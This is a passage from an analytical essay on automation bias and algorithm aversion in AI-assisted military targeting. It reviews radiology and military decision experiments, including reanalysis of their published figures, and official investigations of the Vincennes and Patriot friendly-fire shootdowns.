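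The reviewer with d′ = 1.68 in the earlier example missed 20 per cent of wrong nominations and objected to 20 per cent of sound ones. Suppose that after weeks of mostly sound nominations, the same reviewer objects to only 5 per cent of the sound ones. With sensitivity unchanged, the reviewer now misses about 49 per cent of the wrong ones. In a batch of 1,000 nominations with 50 wrong, unjustified objections fall from 190 to about 48, and missed errors rise from 10 to about 24. Total mistakes fall from 200 to about 72, so a supervisor who counts mistakes without separating the two kinds will see a big improvement.

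Software that filters out errors before people see them could make this worse. If a program removed 40 of the 50 wrong nominations, only about 1 per cent of those left would be wrong, and those errors would probably be harder to spot. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) raises a similar concern about AI that sorts mammograms by risk, since sorting changes how common cancer is in each pile and may shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing.

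The prevalence effect may be weaker in targeting than in the laboratory, because target reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a find only if they learned after each case whether they had been right. This held for both novices and experts in one experiment on spotting abnormal blood cells.

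However, feedback seems to have this effect by teaching people how rare the thing is, which a reviewer can also learn from colleagues or from a vendor's accuracy figures. The effect also complicates the suggestion by Berger and colleagues that feedback helps people learn when to trust AI, because the same feedback could teach them that errors are hardly worth looking for.

### Does expertise protect people?

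A radiologist reading a scan is probably the closest civilian parallel to a targeteer studying a satellite photograph. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested score that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

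| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right. The gap between the columns overstates the harm because it combines what readers lost from wrong suggestions with anything they gained from correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not apply in working hospitals.

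A later experiment with real software is more encouraging about experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans. In half of the 20 scans, the software had marked at least one healthy artery as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated those arteries as certainly clear 63 per cent of the time without the software, but only 23 per cent of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63 per cent of the time either way.

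There were only three very experienced readers, so their results don't overturn the earlier finding. The tasks also differ. Experts can reasonably disagree about a score on a scale, so a suggested score can shift their choice somewhat without seeming absurd, whereas the question of whether a loop in an artery is a bulge has a definite answer. Deciding whether a walled compound is a barracks seems closer to choosing a score.

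The software also helped the inexperienced readers in Kim's experiment, who found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A military that took such software away from its junior analysts to protect them from false findings might lose more than it gained.

A suggestion can also influence a judgment by coming first. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to interpret evidence as fitting it. If a file opens with the words "active vehicle depot", a reviewer may read a row of buses as transport for troops. Kim and colleagues told their readers to examine the software's marks before the original scans, which is the order most likely to cause anchoring. They did not test the reverse order, so we can't tell from their results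 how much of the effect came from anchoring.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists judged mammograms, looked at the AI's output and then judged them again. Some changed their score because the AI had pointed to something they'd overlooked. Others kept the same score and became more confident in it, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The researchers suggest that this may be "passive reassurance", in which agreement from the AI raises confidence without a second look at the image. A trainee who has made the same mistake as the AI therefore becomes more confident in it.

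Language models may make all of this worse, because they write fluently and sound certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Language models can mislead trained people, though. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

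### Does a second person help?

People tend to relax when others share a task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone to test whether a partner protects against automation bias. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation hadn't announced and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them.

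That is a surprisingly bad result for the second person. One explanation is social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share a task. Another is that the same display misled both people, however hard they worked.

Having two people search together does not make them better at finding rare things. Wolfe and colleagues tried this as one of seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that it did not help.

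Skitka and colleagues also trained people about automation bias, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This result qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. The difference makes sense because a trained person can question a recommendation they see, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look for a clinic that the software missed.

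Legal concerns and colleagues' reactions can also make it harder to disagree with the machine. Two of the radiologists in Kim's experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when a report mentions an AI finding, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to explain why. Deferring to a false alarm usually leads to an extra scan in medicine, but it could lead to an attack in targeting. A targeting reviewer may also have to explain to several people why they rejected a target, but may not have to explain approving one.

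### Time pressure and dismissed warnings

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, did much of the early work on these problems in military software. In 2004 she wrote about automation bias in decision aids for urgent tasks, including retargeting the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect to a new target in flight. Tests of a simple mock-up of a retargeting aid showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily make controllers perform better.

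In another experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, although they did not clearly change how they solved the problem. A study of operators supervising several drones at once found evidence of automation bias among those using "management by exception", in which the software goes ahead unless a person intervenes, so running out of time has the same effect as approving.

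Lack of time can produce all three behaviours, because a hurried reviewer is less able to test a recommendation, look for something the software did not mention, or check whether a warning is justified.

Warnings can work very well when they are correct, and in the prescribing experiment correct alerts greatly reduced errors. But people who see many false warnings have good reason to discount the next one. The program in the earlier example flagged 230 nominations, of which 190 were sound. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 83 per cent of the time but would approve all 40 wrong targets that the program had caught.

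The mammogram readers in the Nottingham study also resisted the tool's false alarms far better than its failures to mark a cancer. Of the healthy patients whom the tool wrongly marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 21 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the tool. The researchers think readers may dismiss false marks. The tool's low suspicion scores may instead have reassured them. In one normal case that AuntMinnie describes, the highest score was 35 per cent, and the number of readers who wrongly suspected cancer fell from six to two.

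The same reviewer can easily accept the software's nominations and ignore its warnings, because each is the quickest way to finish the file. Telling that reviewer to trust the software less might lead them to handle nominations better but warnings worse.

### When is it reasonable to accept advice unchecked?

Some of what looks like bias may be a sensible use of time. If a machine is usually right and checking is slow, a person who checks everything will get little else done. Sometimes checking is harmful. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the right angle, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely.

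If p is the chance that a nomination is wrong and c is the chance that a check reveals the error, reviewers must make 1/(pc) checks on average to stop one wrong target. With p = 5 per cent and c = 80 per cent, that is 25 checks. If each takes an hour, analysts spend 25 hours for each wrong attack they prevent. With p = 1 per cent, they spend 125 hours. Delay is dangerous when the target is a missile launcher about to fire, but when it is a building that will still be there tomorrow, spending 125 hours to avoid bombing a clinic seems worthwhile.

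A reviewer might accept a wrong recommendation because checking it takes the reviewer's time, while someone else suffers from the mistake. Accepting the advice can be reasonable for a tired analyst with a long queue, even if it is a bad policy for the army.

The defence is also weak when the case isn't typical. A program that is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall might be wrong 30 per cent of the time about sites whose newest photograph is eight years old. For those sites, a reviewer would stop one wrong target for about every four checks. A reviewer who relies on the overall accuracy figure will skip the checks that are most worth making.

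Sometimes checking takes almost no effort. Skitka's students could have looked at the gauges on the same screen, which they knew were always right. They were busy steering, so even a glance took some attention, but it's hard to justify following all six wrong instructions to save that attention. The trainee radiologists who classified an image correctly and then followed the AI's wrong estimate had already done the checking. They could defend their choice only by assuming that the AI had information that the image didn't show.

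The catapult launch differs from targeting because the computer measures the aircraft directly and the Navy finds out within seconds whether a launch has worked. Targeting software may rely on a record that nobody has updated for years. If the reviewer can check a recommendation only against that same record, c is close to zero, and no amount of extra time makes the check worth doing. A reviewer who skips the check has judged its value correctly, but the approval still looks as if somebody had checked the recommendation.

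## Do military personnel over-trust AI advice in experiments?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or radiologists. Military personnel might rely on a machine less than these participants did, because they know the consequences of attacking the wrong building. Or they might rely on it more, because their training teaches them to act quickly on what a system shows them.

The few experiments on this question seem to conflict. American cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice, and Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when software recommended it than when intelligence officers did. But civilians in a simulated drone war usually changed their decisions when a robot objected at random. The experiments measured different things, and some of the conflict disappears when their results are put on the same scale.

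### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets in a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They came from a larger survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with the same task and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

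Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and found out after each whether they were right. Then they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to work out the answer, while in the five harder ones one of the three features was completely hidden.

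After their first answer in each round, participants usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then keep or change their answer. In about one in nine rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so its accuracy did not depend on whether the adviser was an AI or a human, or on how the survey described the adviser's testing.

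Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), while members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

The paper also gives higher rates, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The lower rates are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The higher rates come from a statistical model of only the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. If the advice was wrong in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, their 20 mistakes are about 8 per cent of that half, close to the adjusted figure.

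An army estimating how often its reviewers would miss a wrong nomination should use the higher pair of rates, because they cover only cases where the machine was wrong. The cadets' rate is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 per cent), but its interval doesn't overlap with the public's (15.0 to 21.3 per cent).

### Did participants really reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

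These aversion rates are probably much too high. The paper says its analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the reported totals of 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public are close to the expected number of all easier trials with AI advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and AI advice was due in four-ninths of them, which comes to about 524 trials for 236 cadets. The same calculation gives 1,560 for the public. Random advice would contradict the first answer only about half the time, so counting only disagreements should have left roughly 260 and 780 trials.

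The analysis therefore appears to have included every easier trial with AI advice and counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and stuck with it would then count as averse to algorithms.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. About 258 of the cadets' trials should have had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets rejected almost 90 per cent of the good advice. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. If they did equally well on first sight in the easier rounds, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 trials. That would leave 59 trials where the cadet was wrong and the AI was right, with about 30 real rejections among them. The true number could be quite different, because the practice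 rounds had no time limit. Real aversion may still be common, but the 44 per cent figure does not show how common.

The same counting would affect the figures for automation bias. Suppose a cadet wrongly calls an enemy aircraft friendly, the AI makes the same mistake, and the cadet keeps the answer. The trial counts as a correct rejection of bad advice because the cadet didn't switch. The equivalent in targeting would be a wrong target that passed review.

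The totals offer some support for the view that the cadets used advice well. If half of the trials had correct advice, cadets switched to a right answer about 30 times and to a wrong one 20 times, while the public switched to a right answer about 80 times and to a wrong one 143 times. The cadets were more stubborn, but they also seem to have been better at telling when to change their minds. An uneven split between right and wrong advice would change these estimates.

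### Was it their training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on technology and decision-making explains the cadets' results, but say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. Thirty-three of the 236 answered both of the survey's AI quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people in the full public survey. Yet knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the statistical model accounted for which group a person belonged to.

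The cadets and the public also differed in other ways. The cadets were mostly men, fewer than half of those invited took part, and they answered three years after the public, when more people had used AI tools. They were also much better at the task. The public got only 52 per cent right in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers. People who have just learned that they are guessing lose little by deferring to an adviser, so some of the public's "automation bias" may have been reasonable. Practice scores can't explain the whole gap, because a large difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for them.

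Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but the description did not predict accuracy, since advisers described as tested were wrong just as often. A targeteer who trusts software because of a vendor's account of its testing could make the same mistake.

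### Nine thousand adults

The full public survey by Horowitz and Kahn had about 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In the main results, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people's background in AI to matter, and combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. With other characteristics held at their averages, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25 per cent for people in between, and fell to 16 per cent for people with the highest scores. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this interpretation, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who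 know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

However, people who often switched their answers might have been correcting errors rather than making them, since the advice was right half the time. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, because three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1.

A smaller analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring errors. It covers people who did badly in practice. When those with the least background in AI switched answers after AI advice, about half of their switches replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The share was nearly 70 per cent among those with the most background. This fits the claim that knowing about AI helps people use it, but people who know more about AI may also differ in education or attention.

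People who were better at the task were less willing to follow the AI. Respondents who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. But advice from a human analyst with extensive testing and training led people to change their answers about 24 per cent of the time, whatever their practice score.

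This could be a problem in targeting, where later reviewers often see the software's nomination after a targeteer has put it in a folder and signed it. A skilled reviewer who would question the software's claim might accept the same claim from a trained colleague, even if the colleague only copied it.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a much more realistic setting. It tested a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where collateral damage was high. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion.

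The University of Haifa's page *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a project by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross that uses a survey to place military personnel in simulated decisions. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) discusses what appears to be the same study. He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI software, but that more detailed information eliminated the difference. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

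These findings are about willingness to approve strikes. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions a wrong recommendation or reports how often participants caught one. If every recommendation was sound, the experiments can't show how well people catch errors.

Officers can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it too much. In an invented example, they approve 60 per cent of the strikes that a human analyst recommends and 50 per cent of those that software recommends, and these rates are the same for right and wrong targets. The officers are more wary of the software, but they still approve half of its wrong targets.

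Participants became more cautious when a strike seemed likely to kill many civilians. But this caution would be weakest when the software makes its worst mistakes, such as identifying a school as a barracks, because the estimate of civilian harm would then be too low.

A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's tables, says that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, approval depended partly on participants' feelings, which have nothing to do with whether the building is correctly identified in the file.

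Other military research has found similar distrust. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality, and none of those it advised said they had followed it blindly. But people don't always know how much a machine has influenced them. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their automated aid and still followed many of its wrong instructions.

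An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that avoid this weakness by recording what people did in realistic simulations of lethal-force decisions. The results suggest that people with an AI tool may not always consider its data.

### Deferring to a random robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got a very different result with civilians. They tested 135 American undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

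A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer. It had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, but its advice was actually random. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not find out during the 12 rounds whether they or the robot had been right.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and the online group did so 67.3 per cent of the time. The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but when the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. In the online group, it fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent. Participants changed their decisions about whether to fire about as often as their identifications.

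Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is a fair description of the outcome. The students were right on 72 per cent of their first answers. The robot objected at random, so about 72 per cent of its objections were wrong, and the students would have done better to ignore it.

The participants may not have been unreasonable. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people could have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. But someone who feels they are guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree about half the time. Participants were unsure of themselves, with an average confidence of about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and they received no feedback that could have shown the robot was faulty.

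The robot's agreement was just as meaningless, yet people who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 points more confident on average.

### Putting the results on one scale

The students' 58.3 per cent and the cadets' 3.9 per cent are not comparable. Holbrook and colleagues counted every reversal, including those that corrected a mistake, as a share of the rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues counted only harmful switches, as a share of a total that seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed.

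It is fairer to compare how often people changed their answer when the adviser contradicted them. In the cadet study's tables, cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers after advice of any kind, and the matched public changed 23 per cent. (The text gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, without explaining the difference.) Advice in that experiment should have contradicted the first answer about half the time, and people rarely change an answer after the adviser agrees with it. Doubling the rates in the tables therefore gives rough estimates of 28 per cent for cadets and 46 per cent for the public.

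| Group | Study | Right without advice | Changed answer when contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Point cadets | Kahn and colleagues | 77% (practice) | about 28% |
| Matched public | Kahn and colleagues | 52% (practice) | about 46% |
| Adults in nine countries | Horowitz and Kahn | 53% (practice) | about 46% |
| Students | Holbrook and colleagues | 72% | 58% |
| Adults online | Holbrook and colleagues | 65% | 67% |

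The estimates for the aircraft task combine results for AI and human advisers. The cadets still changed their answers least, but the gap between the experiments is much smaller than in the headline figures. Ability alone doesn't explain the remaining gap, since Holbrook's students were fairly good at their task and changed their answers about twice as often as the cadets.

### Why the results still differ

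One likely reason is that people could work out more for themselves in some tasks than in others. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could check what they saw against a guide, but in the drone task they had to rely on their memory of a symbol that was no longer visible. Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. A targeteer who can see a building's roof but not who uses the building is probably in a position closer to the drone task, because looking at the roof for longer won't show who uses the building.

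How the robot was presented seems to have mattered less. It made no difference whether the students' robot was in the room or on a screen. Online, people reversed their identification 67.9 per cent of the time when a humanlike robot spoke to them and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel high by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and participants still deferred to the robot. Shereshevsky, by contrast, gives high stakes as a reason to expect aversion to algorithms in targeting, because they are supposed to make people warier.

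The Israeli experiments may have produced the opposite result because they addressed a different question. Approving a strike involves judging both whether the target has been correctly identified and whether the military gain is worth the expected deaths. People may trust a machine's factual information but reject its recommendations. One participant in *Robots in the moral loop* called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Such a reviewer might think hard about whether to bomb a barracks but fail to check that the building is a barracks.

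Participants in both of Holbrook's experiments were also more reluctant to change their minds in favor of killing. Those who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse their answer than those who had first identified enemies. This reluctance gives some protection against software that wrongly labels a clinic a depot, but only if the reviewer has already judged it to be a clinic.

The cadets, the public and Holbrook's participants all gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. Reviewers in targeting rarely form a view first, because they usually start with a nomination that already identifies the place. The earlier evidence on anchoring suggests that people may rely more on the machine's answer when they see it first. If so, these experiments underestimate how often reviewers would accept a wrong nomination.

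Training could explain some of the difference between cadets and civilians, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to receive it. Cadets are also students who will become junior officers, not targeteers. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and people later in their careers.

### What the experiments leave out

The aircraft and drone experiments did not include five conditions that could make targeting errors more likely. Neither the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions testing them.

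Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had no omission errors, because the AI never failed to give an alert that participants were relying on. When no advice arrived, participants moved on to the next aircraft. Testing for omission errors would require telling participants that the AI flags enemy aircraft, withholding some of those alerts, and seeing who notices.

About half of the recommendations in the aircraft and drone tasks were wrong, whereas a fielded system might get only one nomination in twenty wrong, or fewer. People miss rare things more often, so the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent could be too low for a reviewer who sees a wrong nomination once a week.

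The sessions were short, with a median of 12 minutes for the cadets' survey and only 12 rounds in the drone task. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI system that generates fifty targets a day, while a human-led process might find a hundred in a year. It is still unknown how people judge the fortieth target of a shift, or the first one after three weeks of such shifts.

Participants in these experiments had no commander waiting for an answer, and they could disagree with the machine without having to explain themselves or delay an operation. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even if no individual is biased. They propose studying this in laboratory experiments with teams.

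The participants' own evidence was sometimes incomplete but never false. The harder aircraft rounds hid one feature, so participants could not always work out the answer. In the easier rounds and the drone task, anyone who looked carefully and remembered well could find it. To imitate an outdated database, the researchers would have to print the wrong wing shape in the guide and give the AI the same guide. A cadet who checked every feature would then confirm the AI's mistake more reliably than a careless one.

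## What did investigations of earlier mistaken attacks find?

Real attacks often involve conditions that the experiments left out. Official investigators have described four well-known cases: a warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and a drone strike hit an aid worker in Kabul in 2021. The warship and the Patriot batteries used automation that followed fixed rules, not modern AI. In Belgrade and Kabul, people identified the targets using maps, databases and video.

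### The airliner that seemed to be diving

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and followed its normal route to Dubai, which took it towards the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down, killing some 290 people.

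Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his report appears with his superiors' comments in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare what the computers recorded with what the crew remembered.

The Vincennes used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays their position, speed and altitude on the crew's consoles. Aegis detected the airliner just after take-off, and an operator classified it as unknown and assumed hostile. The identification supervisor then checked a list of scheduled airline departures, but the flight didn't match because it had left 27 minutes late.

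The supervisor also checked the aircraft's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, the coded reply that a transponder sends when a radar station queries it. The airliner was replying in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But an indicator at his console briefly showed a code in Mode II, a military mode. The crew had intelligence linking that code to Iranian F-14 fighters, so he announced a possible F-14.

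The Mode II signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. When an operator selected an aircraft on the screen, the selection marker followed it, but the indicator kept checking for replies at the original distance until someone adjusted it by hand. Fogarty found that the supervisor had left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the indicator was still picking up signals from around the airport, which the weather that day carried unusually far. The supervisor linked a real signal to the wrong aircraft.

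Another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers. These screens couldn't show altitude as it changed. The one in front of his air-defence adviser also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the airway was 20 nautical miles wide. The aircraft was well inside the airway, about three miles from the centre, but Rogers took its position as evidence against it being an airliner because he had seen airliners fly straight down the middle.

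Twenty or thirty seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer who relayed aircraft data began reporting that the plane was descending. According to the tapes, it kept climbing from take-off until the missile hit. Another operator later remembered it at 12,000 feet when 25 miles away and at 7,800 feet when 10 miles away, but the system had recorded 8,400 and 12,950 feet at those distances.

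Fogarty offered two explanations for the petty officer's reports. He may have confused the plane's altitude with its range, which really was falling. Or he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which Navy medical experts called "scenario fulfillment". The petty officer was already convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. The crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend.

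The crew's memories can't show which explanation is right, because later events could have altered them. Fogarty traced one man's memory of an altitude of 7,800 feet to the falling wreckage, which passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile struck.

A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. Two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator called up track 4474 and got data for a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The airliner never went faster than about 385 knots, but two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450.

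Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Somebody could still have asked about the old number and got the wrong aircraft's data, and investigators could not recover what Rogers and his senior advisers had called up on their own consoles. But the published timeline includes only one lookup, made when the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so that lookup can't explain why people thought the airliner had dropped below 8,000 feet.

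### Why nobody corrected the mistake

Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his air-defence adviser for everything else. The adviser's console showed the correct altitude, but he didn't look at it before passing on the report of a descent. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. He was also handling the ship's radio reports on both the air and surface battles. The officer who should have provided a second check on the air picture was inexperienced, and the ship's reorganisation for the Gulf had left him working mainly as a console operator.

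Three other crew members supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they might not have reached this conclusion independently. They could all hear the same announcements, so their agreement may have added little to the evidence from the first report.

One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the plane might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, some of the crew also thought it was an airliner. They said they had told their tactical officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to another one. Fogarty recorded no message telling Rogers what the crew or captain of the Sides thought.

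Rogers also consulted the regional task force commander, who agreed that Rogers could fire if he first warned the aircraft. The commander had no usable live data link, so he had to rely on reports from the Vincennes crew and gave his approval without independent evidence.

The warnings did not help either. The crew addressed some to an Iranian fighter on a military frequency and others to an "unknown aircraft" on the international distress frequency. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. Even if the pilot had been listening, he might not have known that the ship meant his aircraft. Rogers took the silence as a sign of hostility, but an airliner would also have been silent if its crew hadn't heard the warnings or recognised that they were meant for them.

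### Did Aegis identify a civilian aircraft?

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes attack as an example of algorithm aversion. They say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) claims instead that Aegis labelled the airliner with a fighter's icon and that automation bias was a primary cause of the attack.

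Neither claim fits the official investigation. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People announced that the aircraft was an F-14 and typed the label. Crootof also says the crew ignored the difference in size between a fighter and an airliner, but the ship's radar operators had no way to tell how big the aircraft was.

Aegis had accurate data on the aircraft's climb and Mode III code. Both fitted an airliner, though neither proved that it was one. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But Aegis gave no judgment for the crew to reject, so this wasn't algorithm aversion in the usual sense. The closest thing to automation bias was the supervisor's trust in the IFF indicator, and after that people mostly trusted each other.

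The reviewing officers disagreed about whether correct data would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Crowe doubted it. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified plane that was heading for the ship, ignoring its warnings, and could have attacked even from 13,000 feet.

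Crowe is right that the correct altitude would not have proved the plane harmless. But when the aircraft was 20 miles away and his adviser asked to fire, Rogers waited because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. A report that the plane was still climbing might have made him wait again, although he had little time left.

The crew's mistaken beliefs about the plane also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

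### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, but batteries could also defend themselves against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radar signals.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The computer's criteria for identifying such missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a jet beginning its descent could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

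The battery queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. This seemed to confirm the computer's classification of the aircraft as a missile, but the computer already used the lack of a reply in making that classification, so the missing reply was not an independent check.

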